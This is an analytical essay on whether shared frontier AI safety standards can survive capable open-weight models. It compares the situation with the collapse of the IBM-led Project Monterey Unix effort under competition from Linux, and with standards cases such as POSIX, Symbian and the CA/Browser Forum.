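# Project Monterey, Linux and whether shared AI safety standards can survive capable open-weight models

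## The comparison and the terms it needs

Project Monterey was an attempt by IBM, the Santa Cruz Operation and Sequent to build one Unix operating system for business servers. It began in 1998 with support from the chipmaker Intel. The companies abandoned it a few years later, as Linux, which anyone could copy for free, was becoming good enough for the same customers. Leading AI developers are now trying to agree on common rules for testing and securing their most capable models, while other developers publish capable models that anyone can download. A reader who knows the Monterey story may expect the common rules to be abandoned too. Whether that expectation is right depends on how similar the two cases are, and comparing them requires some definitions.

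### Unix, Linux and Monterey

An operating system is software that connects a computer's hardware with the programs people run on it. AT&T developed Unix in the late 1960s and licensed it to other companies, which made and sold their own versions, according to the Tenth Circuit's *The SCO Group, Inc. v. International Business Machines Corporation* (2018), a US appeals court ruling in a lawsuit that grew out of Monterey. IBM's version, AIX, ran on IBM's own Power processors. Santa Cruz sold a version for Intel's cheaper chips and by 1998 held 80 percent of that market. A program written for one Unix often needed rework to run on another, and by the late 1980s the database company Informix was developing its software for more than 100 Unix systems.

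Linux works much like Unix, but it is free to use, and anyone may read and change its code. In the late 1990s it ran mostly on machines smaller than the business servers Monterey's partners were targeting.

Monterey was a shared platform, meaning one product that several companies build together and each sell. A shared standard is a looser arrangement in which separate companies agree that they or their products will meet a common set of requirements. Two companies can meet the same standard without sharing any code, and each can still sell something the other does not have.

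### What a safety standard contains

From here on, "safety standard" means a shared standard for how AI developers test, secure, release and report on their most capable models. No complete one exists yet. The nearest thing is a set of overlapping company policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve of these policies and finds nine recurring elements.

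| Element | What the company undertakes | Policies that include it (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | To name the abilities at which a model would pose severe risk and need new protections | 9 |
| Security of model weights | To keep outsiders from stealing the trained model | 11 |
| Deployment safeguards | To limit access and block dangerous uses | 12 |
| Halting deployment | To hold back a model whose safeguards are not ready | 9 |
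| Halting development | To stop building such a model | 8 |
| Full elicitation | To test in a way that does not underestimate the model | 7 |
| Timing of tests | To test at stated points, such as before release | 9 |
| Accountability | To have people inside and outside the company oversee the policy | 12 |
| Updating | To revise the policy periodically | 12 |

The counts overstate how much the companies agree, because METR included stated intentions along with firm commitments and the companies do not all address the same dangers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each covered biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research, while Cohere's policy dealt with malware, insecure code and unlawful discrimination. Full elicitation, the element with the fewest adopters, would also be hard for outsiders to check, since a low score can result from either a weak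 test or a weak model.

A capability threshold matters because of the duty attached to it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". The company does not deploy a model that has reached High in a risk area until it has sufficiently minimized the associated risk. A model that reaches Critical needs safeguards even during development. In biology and chemistry, High means that the model could give meaningful help to a novice, someone with basic technical training, in creating a known threat. OpenAI measures that help against the tools available in 2021, so the release of a stronger free model does not change the baseline. In July 2026 the company applied the framework to GPT-5.6, a family of three models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and describes safeguards suited to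 each model's abilities. None of them reached High in AI self-improvement, so the duty did not apply in that area.

OpenAI itself decides whether a model has crossed the line. An internal advisory group makes recommendations and the company's leadership makes the final decision, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The judgment can err towards caution. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* says the company applied the High safeguards for biology to that earlier product although it lacked definitive evidence that the model met the definition. A company can also err by not declaring that a model has crossed a threshold. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, reports that Anthropic rewrote its own policy partly because crossing a threshold would have required very costly measures or even a pause, which gave it an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one.

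Reporting and audits are meant to make such judgments visible to others. Anthropic's current policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has sections on risk reports and outside review. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic recalled hoping from early on that policies like this would become voluntary industry standards or inform legislation.

That is now closer to happening. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a joint body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The three companies hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards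 Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the companies are modelling it on FINRA, the body through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves, and plan to set rules for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying auditors. The companies had not said what the body could do to a member that broke the rules. Separately, six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 under the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

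So the shared standard only partly exists, because the company policies and some legal duties are in place but the body that would turn them into one set of requirements is still being planned.

### Closed and open-weight models

Training an AI model produces its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it responds. A closed model's weights stay on servers that the developer or a licensed partner runs, and users can reach the model only through those servers. This lets the developer watch for misuse, close an account or repair a failed safeguard.

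An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) explained in *Beyond the Binary* why releasing one is a different kind of decision. Nobody can recall the copies. Users can cheaply remove the model's safeguards by training it further on data they choose, and well-meaning users sometimes weaken the safeguards by accident in the same way. A licence can forbid harmful uses, but the developer has little power to enforce it.

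"Open-weight" is also narrower than "open-source". A Linux user has the source code and can rebuild the system from it. Developers of open-weight models often withhold the training data and training code, so users can alter the model but cannot recreate it from scratch. The label also covers very different models. Özcan and colleagues found that, among the ten text models most downloaded from the Hugging Face repository in mid-2025, some were about 400 times larger than others. The comparison with Linux concerns only open-weight models that come close to the best closed ones, since a small model that summarises email puts no pressure on anyone's safety policy.

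A safety standard can still apply to open-weight developers. A company that plans to publish its weights can first test the model, compare the results with a threshold, report them and give auditors access. It cannot keep the weights secure after publishing them, and any filter that runs on its own servers won't apply to downloaded copies. Meta, one of the twelve companies in METR's comparison, released its most advanced models with open weights in 2025. Özcan and colleagues noted that it published no assessment of them against its own framework. They also found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when a developer may release weights, so one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

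### The argument

With these terms in place, the pessimistic reading of Monterey becomes an argument with five premises:

1. A maturing free rival ended Monterey.
2. A shared safety standard resembles a shared platform in the ways that mattered.
3. Open-weight models resemble Linux in the ways that mattered.
4. Such a rival gives members of the standard reason to relax their duties or to leave.
5. Nothing else holds them to it.

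Anyone who accepts all five premises has to take seriously the conclusion that the standard fails. Rejecting one premise leaves room to doubt that conclusion, but the standard might still collapse for an unrelated reason, such as a quarrel among its members.

The argument depends on the phrase "in the ways that mattered." Monterey was a product that needed buyers, so each customer who chose Linux was a lost sale. A safety standard has no buyers to lose. A customer who moves to a free model takes revenue from a member company, and this weakens the standard only if the company responds by cutting its safety work. The likeness in premise 2 therefore depends on the members' finances and is less direct than it first looks. Linux and open-weight models are both free to use and open to modification, but this establishes premise 3 only if those features were the ones that counted against Monterey,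 and if the supply of free models is as hard to shut off as the supply of Linux.

Premise 4 already has some support, because safeguards take time. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic delayed its latest model by six weeks to strengthen protections against unauthorized hacking. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the wait could grow longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory. A competitor that skips such work can use those weeks to win customers. According to GovAI's summary of Anthropic's reasoning, a company that slows down while others do not will fall behind, and less responsible developers may take the lead. Some safety policies contain a competitor clause, which lets a company lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model with weaker ones. But a careless rival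 with a closed model would create the same pressure. To support the comparison with Linux, the evidence has to show that free, downloadable models add to the pressure closed developers already put on one another.

Premise 5 is the most sweeping, and a single effective constraint would refute it. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quoted alongside the company policies, already requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. How much this constrains them depends on what the law lets them write into the framework and how easily it lets them change it.

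### Three ways a standard can fail

"The standard fails" can describe three different events, which call for different evidence.

Members may leave openly. A company withdraws from the joint body or scraps its policy, and everyone can see it.

Members may stay but weaken their duties by raising a threshold, shortening a test or redefining sufficient protection, while still supporting the standard in public. This is harder to detect than leaving, because all twelve policies that METR studied provide for revision, and a revised rule may reflect better knowledge of the risk. Detecting it requires comparing the old and new duties and asking why the company changed them. Monterey is a loose precedent, since IBM was still publicly declaring its commitment in December 2000, months after executives had recommended internally that it drop the project.

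A standard may also hold among its members while most use moves to models outside it. Every audit would come back clean, but the audits would cover a shrinking share of AI use. The planned standards authority could have this problem from the start. In *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, 李 relayed that Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to fall under the authority's first round of evaluations, although their models could come under its rules later if they became capable enough.

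The five premises lead towards the first two outcomes because premises 4 and 5 concern what members do. Use can shift to outside models without either premise holding, even if every member behaves well, provided that the outside models are good enough and their developers do not join. Counting users would not be enough to judge how serious the shift was. A standard that covered nine tenths of all use would still offer little protection against biological attack if the few people planning one could rely on a model in the remaining tenth.

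### What one historical case can prove

Monterey shows that a large company can join a common project, support a free alternative at the same time and drop the common project. The case also points to a mechanism to look for elsewhere, in which a member gains more from the rival than from the partnership.

The Monterey case cannot show how often this happens, and it is a poor guide to causes because Intel delivered the Itanium chip late while Linux, the free rival, was improving. According to the Tenth Circuit, IBM turned its attention to Linux because the delays had already reduced interest in Monterey's product. The court was deciding whether the case should go to a jury, so it read disputed facts in favour of SCO, the company that had bought Santa Cruz's Unix business and was suing IBM. Its account is therefore one that a jury could have accepted, rather than a finding of what happened.

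The comparison also has a selection problem. People who worry about shared safety standards cite Monterey because it collapsed. Shared arrangements that survived competition from a free rival are less memorable, but without them we can't tell whether Monterey was typical.

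## Why Project Monterey ended

Monterey depended on Itanium, a processor that Intel had announced in 1994 but not yet built. Itanium would handle data 64 bits at a time, while Intel's existing processors handled 32. By 1997 analysts and computer makers expected it to sell so well that companies such as IBM could no longer afford to make their own processors, according to *SCO, Groklaw and the Monterey mystery that never was*, a 2005 article from the technology news site The Register. IBM wanted a Unix that would run on Itanium in case the forecast came true, but it also kept developing its own Power processors.

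### What each partner brought and kept

IBM sold almost no Unix for Intel machines, and its AIX descended from an older version of Unix than the one Santa Cruz had licensed. Santa Cruz's older product was strongest in retail and distribution and could not handle very large workloads. To sell to big companies, Santa Cruz needed a richer partner. It had tried a similar alliance with Hewlett-Packard, which Computerworld's *Column* called Gemini, and had then talked to Sequent and Compaq about making their systems compatible. Sequent, which built large Intel servers with many processors, left its project with Compaq to join IBM.

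The companies announced Monterey on 26 October 1998. IBM's *Project Monterey* (1999), a paper for customers, set out who would supply what.

| Company | Main contribution | Business it kept |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | AIX as the base of the new system, plus management tools | AIX on its own Power servers, which it still recommended for critical work |
| Santa Cruz | Parts of its UnixWare system, including a way to run 32-bit Intel programs | UnixWare on 32-bit Intel chips |
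| Sequent | Technology for servers with many processors | Its large Intel servers |
| Intel | Engineering help and, with IBM, money for software companies | Chips that could run any operating system |

Project Monterey was really three products, although IBM described it as a single product line. Computerworld's *IBM Rallies Behind 64-Bit Unix Version* (1998) reported that the versions for 32-bit Intel chips, Itanium and Power would eventually merge. Until then, only the Itanium version was new, and each company could keep selling its existing products. IBM reassured its own customers that AIX would continue, as Computerworld's *IBM* (1999) reported.

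Santa Cruz depended on the project more than IBM did. Santa Cruz and Sequent planned to make Monterey the 64-bit successor to their own systems, according to a launch report by the journalist William Fellows. If it failed, IBM would still have AIX on Power, while Santa Cruz would have an ageing 32-bit product and no replacement. Santa Cruz was also the junior partner in engineering. An analysis of its own 1998 filing, relayed in Linux Today's *Who Really Contributed the High-End Tech to Project Monterey?*, concluded that IBM and Sequent were to supply most of the technology for large servers. The contract gave the companies little financial stake in each other's success. It stated that they were forming no partnership or joint venture and would share no profits or losses, as the Tenth Circuit noted.

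IBM completed its purchase of Sequent in September 1999, according to Tech Insider's *SCO v IBM et al* (2016), a timeline of documents from the case. This shifted the balance further, since Santa Cruz was now the only company outside IBM building the system.

### A chip two years late

Intel's original target for Itanium was 1999. Six months before the partners signed, Intel announced a year's delay, so they knew the chip would miss that date. The trade publication ARN gave the new date as mid-2000.

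That first delay did Monterey little harm. Fellows estimated that the software was 18 to 24 months from launch, which meant between April and October 2000, so even a chip delivered on time would have arrived before Monterey was ready. The engineers also kept to their schedule. In April 1999 IBM (1999) and its partners announced that, after less than five months of work, a prototype was running on Intel's simulator, a program that imitates the unfinished chip. By September the software was running on an early copy of the chip.

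The second delay was much more damaging. Itanium slipped by another year, to 2001, and computer makers were by then saying that its successor would be the first version to take seriously, according to The Register. Meanwhile, Intel's 32-bit chips were getting faster and selling well, which gave customers less reason to move to Itanium. The delay left Monterey's developers with a system that largely worked but no machines to sell it on.

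### IBM supports the rival

IBM announced its support for Linux in March 1999, five months after signing the Monterey agreement. At about the same time, another group of companies began Project Trillian, an effort to adapt Linux to run on Itanium. VA Linux Systems, Intel and Hewlett-Packard started the project, according to The Register's *Trillian team releases IA-64 Linux to open source community* (2000). IBM had joined by August 1999. Computable's *IBM steunt 64 bit Linux project Trillian* (1999), from the Dutch trade press, noted that IBM's contribution was still unclear and that sceptics saw the move mainly as a gesture against Microsoft.

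So Intel and IBM were each helping to build two operating systems for the same unfinished chip. The members listed in Red Hat's *Leading Linux Distributors Join the Trillian Project* also include Caldera, the Linux company that would soon buy Santa Cruz's Unix business.

The Trillian Project (2000) released its source code on 2 February 2000, more than a year before customers could buy an Itanium server. *Trillian Linux Consortium Brings 64-Bit Linux to Itanium* (Bekker, 2000) made clear that this was test code for developers. The release did not prove that Linux could run a bank's main database, but it meant that Monterey would face a free competitor from its first day on sale. Later that year, The Register's *IBM Unix hit by false Falco* predicted that the two systems would be ready at about the same time. If Itanium had appeared in mid-2000, Monterey would have had only a small lead over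 Linux, and the further delay removed even that.

IBM said publicly in August 1999 that it backed both Monterey and Linux because they served different customers, with Monterey for large business servers and Linux for smaller machines. It repeated this to Santa Cruz in a private meeting the following January. Inside the company, one executive called the distinction "a fragile one" because IBM was working as fast as it could to make Linux competitive on bigger servers too.

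IBM's leaders changed strategy in late 1999. Sam Palmisano took over the server business in October and presented a company-wide Linux plan to the chief executive on 22 December. In January 2000 IBM announced that Linux was a priority for the whole company. The internal advice to drop Monterey came that same winter, according to the Tenth Circuit, and in July 2000 another report recommended a "significant reduction in emphasis" on the project.

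By August 2000 an IBM manager, David Turek, was describing Monterey in the past tense. He told The Register that its purpose had been to make AIX a full 64-bit system that ran on both Power and Itanium, "and we have done that." The resulting product was AIX 5L, where the L stood for Linux. Emigh (2000), in *IBM Kills Project Monterey*, took this to mean that the joint venture was dead. Caldera's chief executive, Ransom Love, objected in HPCwire (2000) that IBM had no right to declare a joint project finished, although he agreed that it had met many of its goals.

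Part of this was an argument over words. IBM could reasonably say that the work was complete, since Monterey's code was going into AIX. Linux Today's *Smart Partner* quotes a less generous comparison, to building a car and then taking it apart to use the pieces in a different one. Santa Cruz had joined a family of Unix products that included UnixWare, and IBM no longer planned to sell that family. In September, IBM's director of Unix strategy, Deepak Advanti, described a plan built on AIX and Linux, with no role for UnixWare. According to Webster (2000) in *ZDNet UK*, he said that Linux had become the dominant high-volume system for 32-bit machines over the previous year.

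Santa Cruz had also been preparing for other outcomes. In October 1999 the company, then trading as SCO, became the largest outside investor in a Linux retailer and began offering consulting to the customers of a Linux distributor. One of its executives told Sm@rt Partner (2000) that it had also been planning its own Unix product before it agreed to sell to Caldera. But these precautions were small, and the company's main income still came from Unix.

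### Why IBM released a product it was not trying to sell

IBM did not formally end the project until June 2001. The contract gave it a reason to wait.

By default, IBM could use Santa Cruz's code only to develop the Itanium product. But IBM would receive a worldwide, royalty-free licence to any of that code included in the product's first release, and could then put it into the AIX it sold on its own Power machines. The release had to be generally available, so a test version did not count. The Tenth Circuit observed that IBM did not appear to dispute this reading, and cited an internal memo in which IBM recognised that withdrawing from Monterey would mean losing access to the code.

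IBM's licence to Santa Cruz's code depended on Monterey being released, regardless of how well it sold. If IBM had abandoned the project in 2000, it would have lost its rights to that code. Making Monterey succeed would have required marketing, customer support and years of further development. For a company that had lost interest in selling Monterey but still wanted the code, the cheapest course was to release something just complete enough to qualify.

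SCO, as Caldera later renamed itself, accused IBM of doing that. On 4 May 2001 IBM released a version of the Itanium system free of charge, without support, marketing or an entry on its price lists. The release also lacked a compiler, which translates source code into instructions a processor can run. The same day, a new version of AIX for Power, containing Santa Cruz's code, went on general sale. One IBM employee had written that the company needed to make the Itanium release generally available "to gain rights" to the code, and that "I know the fine lines we are walking here." A strategy document described shipping the product in "stealth mode only" and withdrawing it that summer.

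Other evidence favoured IBM. In an internal email, one of its executives defended the release as stable and good enough to ship. IBM has always maintained that it obtained the licence properly.

IBM issued 32 licences for the Itanium system in 2001 and fewer in 2002. Groklaw, a website that followed the lawsuit, lists an internal email from 2002 about the project under the title "No One Wants It". The licence figures are better evidence of how little IBM was trying than of customers choosing Linux over Monterey. Very few people could have chosen Monterey, since IBM was not promoting it and the chip it needed had barely arrived.

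### Who could afford a free operating system

Customers who ran Linux on an IBM server paid for the server but not the operating system. IBM also sold databases, management tools and other business software that ran on Linux, along with help installing them. Free Linux lowered the total price without reducing what IBM charged for its own products and services, and other companies shared the cost of improving Linux. IBM risked losing some AIX customers, but it limited that risk by keeping AIX as its system for the most demanding work, which Linux could not yet handle in 2000.

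Santa Cruz's product was the operating system, so when a customer moved to Linux, the company lost the sale and had no server business to make up for it. Revenue fell by 74 percent from 2000 to 2002, according to evidence cited by the Tenth Circuit.

SCO blamed that fall partly on IBM, alleging that IBM began passing confidential Unix technology to Linux developers in February 2000. The timing makes this unlikely to be the main cause. By late summer 2000, The Register was already reporting that UnixWare's revenue over the latest two quarters had been half its earlier level, and code handed over in February could hardly have reached enough finished Linux products by then to do such damage. The Register attributed the decline to Windows 2000 as well as to Linux and similar free systems, which together had taken most of the growth in the server market.

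Linux did most of its early damage on 32-bit Intel machines, the market Santa Cruz had kept for itself, where Linux was already good enough. It had not yet beaten Monterey on large 64-bit servers, because nobody was selling Monterey there. But Santa Cruz was losing half its income in its own market, so it was in no position to hold IBM to a joint project. In August 2000 it agreed to sell its Unix business to Caldera, which made its money from Linux and had little reason to fund a competing Unix for Itanium.

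### How the lawsuit ended

Caldera, by then renamed SCO, sued IBM in 2003. The case first centred on code that IBM had allegedly given to Linux. After examining IBM's files, SCO shifted its main argument to the code in AIX for Power. A district court ruled for IBM in 2016 without a trial. In 2018 the Tenth Circuit, reading disputed facts in SCO's favour, revived the AIX claim and sent it back for a jury to decide.

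No jury ever decided the dispute between SCO and IBM. SCO had been bankrupt since 2007, and in 2021 its trustee settled with IBM for $14.25 million, according to Practical Technology. In a filing quoted in Slashdot's *After 18 Years, SCO's IBM Litigation May Be Settled for $14.5 Million*, the trustee expected to win in the end but saw a real risk of losing. Even a win might have brought in less than the settlement, because a clause in the Monterey agreement could have capped damages at $5 million. The settlement is therefore weak evidence of who was right.

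In a second case, Xinuos, which had bought SCO's software business in 2011, sued IBM for copyright infringement in 2021. In August 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit held in *Xinuos, Inc. v. IBM* that the claim came too late. IBM did not deny putting Monterey code into its own products, but argued that the agreement gave it the right to do so. The ruling did not decide whether IBM had that right, as The Next Web's *The 28-year fight over who owns Linux is nearly over* pointed out. Xinuos intended to ask the full court to rehear the case, according to Techzine's *A stale Unix case haunts IBM*.

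SCO never proved its larger accusation, that IBM deceived its partner, but the documents quoted in these rulings remain useful because nobody disputes that IBM's executives wrote them.

### Whether IBM planned to leave from the start

Pamela Jones, who ran Groklaw, argued in 2005 for roughly the view that Monterey was only meant to last until Linux was ready. If so, Linux did not end a serious common project, and the case has little to teach about how such projects fail. In a passage reproduced by Webster (2005), in *Groklaw*, the site called Monterey a "stepping stone to Linux" and AIX 5L a stopgap to keep Unix customers until Linux could serve large companies. A second article, excerpted in Linux Today's *Groklaw*, claimed that all the partners, including Santa Cruz, had known this. That would have helped IBM in court, because a company that knew the plan could not easily complain of being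 misled.

The Register rejected the claim. Its reporter had attended four of Santa Cruz's annual conferences between 1998 and 2001 and had dealt with the partners directly. Groklaw's best evidence was an IBM marketing document that predicted Linux would become the standard platform for developing applications. The Register replied that customers may develop a program on one system and run it on another. It also noted that the document appeared in March 2000, on the day The New York Times described IBM's new Linux strategy, when IBM wanted to calm customers who had chosen AIX or Monterey. Groklaw also cited an engineer's forecast about Linux, made in August 2001, after IBM had ended the project.

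The Register's account is more convincing for 1998. If IBM had planned from the start to replace Monterey with Linux, its executives would have had little need to recommend the change in late 1999. IBM and Intel had also offered software companies millions of dollars to support the system. Groklaw's reading fits 2000 much better. By that spring, IBM saw Linux as the future for most of its customers, and Monterey had become a source of parts for AIX.

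### Which cause mattered most

Linux and the Itanium delay are hard to separate as causes because each increased the other's effect. The delay gave Linux time to catch up, and IBM could work on Linux while it waited for the chip.

If Linux had never become a serious option, Monterey would still have reached the market in 2001 on a disappointing chip. Hewlett-Packard, Sun and Compaq would still have been backing competing Unix systems for the same chip, and Microsoft would still have been preparing a 64-bit Windows. Santa Cruz would still have been losing customers to Windows 2000. But IBM would have had good reason to continue, because it would have had no other Unix-like system to offer on Intel machines. The most likely result is a modest IBM product, AIX for Itanium, with Santa Cruz reduced to a supplier or bought outright. The software might have lasted for years, though probably not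 as a joint effort.

If Itanium had arrived in mid-2000, the partners could have released a working system to paying customers, and IBM would have earned its licence without any argument over what counted as a release. Having customers would also have made the product harder to abandon. But IBM had adopted its Linux strategy by December 1999, when the chip was still expected the following year, so an on-time Itanium would probably only have delayed the break.

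A stronger partner could have made it harder for IBM to leave. If Santa Cruz had been able to finish the Itanium system alone, or to insist on a contract that tied IBM's licence to actual sales, IBM would have had to choose between supporting the product and giving up the code. Santa Cruz's weakness mainly explains why IBM could leave on such good terms, not why it wanted to leave.

The businesses that the partners kept are a more plausible underlying cause. There is little direct evidence that Monterey failed because of lock-in, a common explanation for the failure of joint Unix projects. In that explanation, each vendor relied on customers who could not easily switch, and so never fully supported a common system. Monterey's partners advertised that UnixWare programs would run unchanged on the Itanium system and that AIX programs would need only recompiling, and Sequent's chairman promoted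 Monterey as freedom from dependence on one vendor. Promotional statements do not prove good faith, but nothing in the record shows that IBM held back compatibility to trap its customers.

The record does show that IBM could profitably use whatever Monterey produced in its Power servers running AIX, whether or not the joint product sold. Without those servers, IBM would have needed Monterey for its largest customers until Linux could handle their work, which in 2000 was still some years away. Monterey would then have been close to the stopgap that Groklaw described, but it would have reached customers before Linux replaced it.

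The first premise of the pessimistic argument, that a maturing free rival ended Monterey, is therefore partly right. IBM probably would not have left when it did without Linux. But Linux contributed by weakening the smaller partner in a neighbouring market and offering IBM a better plan, not by winning Monterey's customers. IBM then spent its own money to carry out that plan. A free rival threatens a joint project most when a leading member can profit from the rival. Among AI companies, a seller of chips or cloud computing fits that description better than a developer whose income comes from access to its own models.

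## Shared products, shared standards and what happens when a free rival arrives

The second premise of the pessimistic argument is that a shared safety standard resembles a shared platform in the ways that mattered to Monterey's fate. IBM could give up Monterey because Linux would do the same job for most of its customers. But a standard serves a different purpose from a product, and standards differ in who benefits when a company follows them.

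### Three things companies can share

A shared platform competes with its free rival for the same place, since a server normally runs only one operating system.

An interface standard is a shared standard for how products connect. It might define which requests a program can make of an operating system and what the system should return. A free rival often has good reason to adopt one, because programs written for the older products will then run on the new one. Each company benefits from following the standard, whatever the others do.

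Following a safety standard takes work, and most of the benefit goes to people other than the developer. Anthropic's six-week delay over hacking safeguards, for example, mainly protected the owners of computers that hackers might otherwise have attacked. A developer with a good safety record may also win cautious customers. But the developer of a free rival model saves time and money by skipping the work, and most of its users won't notice anything missing, so it has little reason of its own to adopt the standard.

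Four cases show how these differences played out.

| Case | Members | Free rival | Who could enforce the rules | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POSIX and the Single UNIX Specification | Unix vendors, working through standards bodies | Linux | The owner of the Unix trademark, which could withhold only the name | Linux adopted most of the interfaces |
| Linux Standard Base | Companies that distributed Linux | None, since every member used Linux | A certification scheme with no power over uncertified products | Faded, with no new version after 2015 |
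| Symbian Foundation | Nokia and other phone makers, network operators and chipmakers | Android | Nobody who could keep a member from leaving | Large members left, and it stopped operating in 2010–11 |
| CA/Browser Forum | Issuers of web certificates and makers of browsers | Let's Encrypt | Browser makers | The free entrant complied, and the rules became stricter |

### Two interface standards with opposite fates

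POSIX, first published in 1988, describes the basic functions that a Unix-like operating system offers to programs. The Single UNIX Specification extended POSIX in the 1990s, and vendors could call a system Unix if it passed the tests. Santa Cruz's UnixWare earned that label in 1996.

Linux developers followed most of these interfaces without pressure from the Unix vendors, because that was the easiest way to make existing Unix programs run on Linux. Most Linux distributors never sought certification, because they valued compatibility more than the name. The match was incomplete, and in 2006 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a report listing conflicts between POSIX and Linux's own specification. Even so, Linux spread the standard to far more machines while taking customers from the companies behind it.

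The specification in that ISO report was the Linux Standard Base. Versions of Linux from different distributors put files in different places and included different supporting software, so a program built for one might not run on another. The Linux Standard Base, first published in June 2001, was meant to let a software company build a program once and run it on every compliant version. Although it had no competing standard and ISO adopted it, only 21 releases of Linux earned certification for version 4.0, published in 2008. Debian, a large volunteer project, gave up on it in 2015 for lack of interest and people, and Ubuntu followed within months. In 2023 a former maintainer called the project "essentially abandoned".

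The members were already distributing the free product, so a free rival cannot explain this. A better explanation is that the distributors did the work of complying while software companies got much of the benefit. Those companies could also just test their programs on the few versions of Linux that their customers used. The standard also suited some distributors better than others. It required support for a package format that Debian did not use, and critics complained that the member companies ignored outside projects.

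The certification tests were another weakness. In 2005 Ulrich Drepper, who maintained a central component of Linux, complained that some tests were wrong. Some distributors had copied the faulty behaviour to pass, while others had obtained waivers, so two certified systems could still be incompatible. A safety standard with poor tests could fail in the same way, because every member could be certified and still provide little protection.

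### Symbian and other joint products

Symbian is the closest of the four cases to Monterey. Phone makers and Psion, a maker of handheld computers, set up the company in 1998 to develop a common operating system for phones. In June 2008 Nokia and nine other companies announced a foundation that would run the system as an open project, and more than 200 companies eventually joined. When the foundation was announced, Google had already gathered 34 companies behind Android, a free system built on Linux. The first version of Android came out in September 2008.

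Motorola, LG, Samsung and Texas Instruments belonged to both groups. LG and Motorola left Symbian's board soon after the foundation began, and Samsung and Sony Ericsson left the foundation in 2010 in favour of Android. In November 2010 the foundation announced that it would shrink to a licensing body without staff, and Nokia took over the software. Three months later Nokia chose Microsoft's Windows Phone as its main system.

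These companies were in a similar position to IBM. They made money from phones or chips, so a free operating system cut their costs without giving away what they sold. But price alone cannot explain their choice, because Symbian's code was also free by 2010. Android had better prospects by then, and Symbian was also losing customers to Apple's iPhone, which ran a closed system.

Joint products also fail for reasons other than a free rival. Santa Cruz's earlier alliance with Hewlett-Packard, known as 3DA, began in 1995 as an attempt to unify the two companies' Unix systems. It had stalled by 1998, too early for Linux to be the likely cause. United Linux, announced in 2002, was a common version of Linux for businesses, built by Caldera, SUSE and two other distributors to compete with Red Hat. SUSE declared it over in January 2004 because of Caldera's lawsuit against IBM and its public attacks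 on Linux. If joint products break down this easily, the end of Monterey is weaker evidence about the effect of free rivals than it first appears.

### Rules for web certificates

The certificate rules are the closest of the four to a safety standard. When someone visits a bank's website, the browser needs evidence that the server belongs to the bank. That evidence is a certificate, a small file that links the site's name to its encryption key. An organisation called a certificate authority, or issuer, signs the file after checking who controls the site.

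Browsers and operating systems contain lists of the certificate issuers they accept. Issuers are sometimes removed for breaking the rules, according to Increment, a software engineering magazine. If a site's certificate comes from an issuer that isn't on the list, visitors see a warning page instead of the site's content. This makes browser makers gatekeepers, whose approval a product needs to reach its users.

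Any accepted certificate issuer can normally vouch for any website, so a careless one endangers sites that have never dealt with it. Aas, Barnes and colleagues (2019) concluded in *Let's Encrypt* that certificates are only as secure as the weakest issuer. Careful checking costs the issuer money but mainly benefits web users who have bought nothing from it. An issuer can therefore save money by putting other people at risk, much as an AI developer can.

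Issuers and browser makers write the rules together in the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body that began in 2005. In 2011 it adopted the Baseline Requirements, a set of minimum rules for issuing certificates. Browser makers enforce the rules by refusing certificates from issuers that break them, because the forum itself cannot fine anyone or close an issuer down.

### How the free issuer got in

Certificates used to be expensive. According to Aas and colleagues, the five largest issuers charged an average of $178 in 2015 for a one-year certificate covering a single site, and Symantec charged $399. Another issuer, StartCom, had given certificates away for non-commercial use since 2011, but charged to cancel them.

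Let's Encrypt opened to the public in December 2015 and charged nothing. The nonprofit Internet Security Research Group (ISRG) runs it, with money mostly from corporate sponsors. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was an early backer, so a gatekeeper helped create the free entrant.

Let's Encrypt still needed the other browsers to accept it as an issuer. It could apply directly to join their lists of accepted issuers, but older phones and computers may take years to recognize a new one. It could also buy the credentials of an issuer already on the lists, for an estimated $1 million to $8 million. It considered buying, but in October 2014 it reached an agreement with IdenTrust, an accepted issuer, to vouch for Let's Encrypt with its own signature. Aas and colleagues recounted that by August 2018 all the major browser and operating system makers had accepted Let's Encrypt in its own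 right. In its ten-year review, ISRG (2025) wrote that it could not have launched the service without IdenTrust.

The founders made compliance cheap by automating it. The software checks that an applicant controls a site and issues the certificate, and staff cannot make exceptions by hand. The software also tests each certificate against the rules and blocks any that produces a warning. Outside firms audit the operation. In early 2018, the researcher Franz Rosén showed that one method of checking control could be fooled on shared servers. Let's Encrypt switched that method off immediately and later replaced it. ISRG spent about $3 million in 2018, a small sum for the world's largest issuer. Let's Encrypt (2025) put its cost for 2025 at about $4.5 million, while supporting more than 500 million websites.

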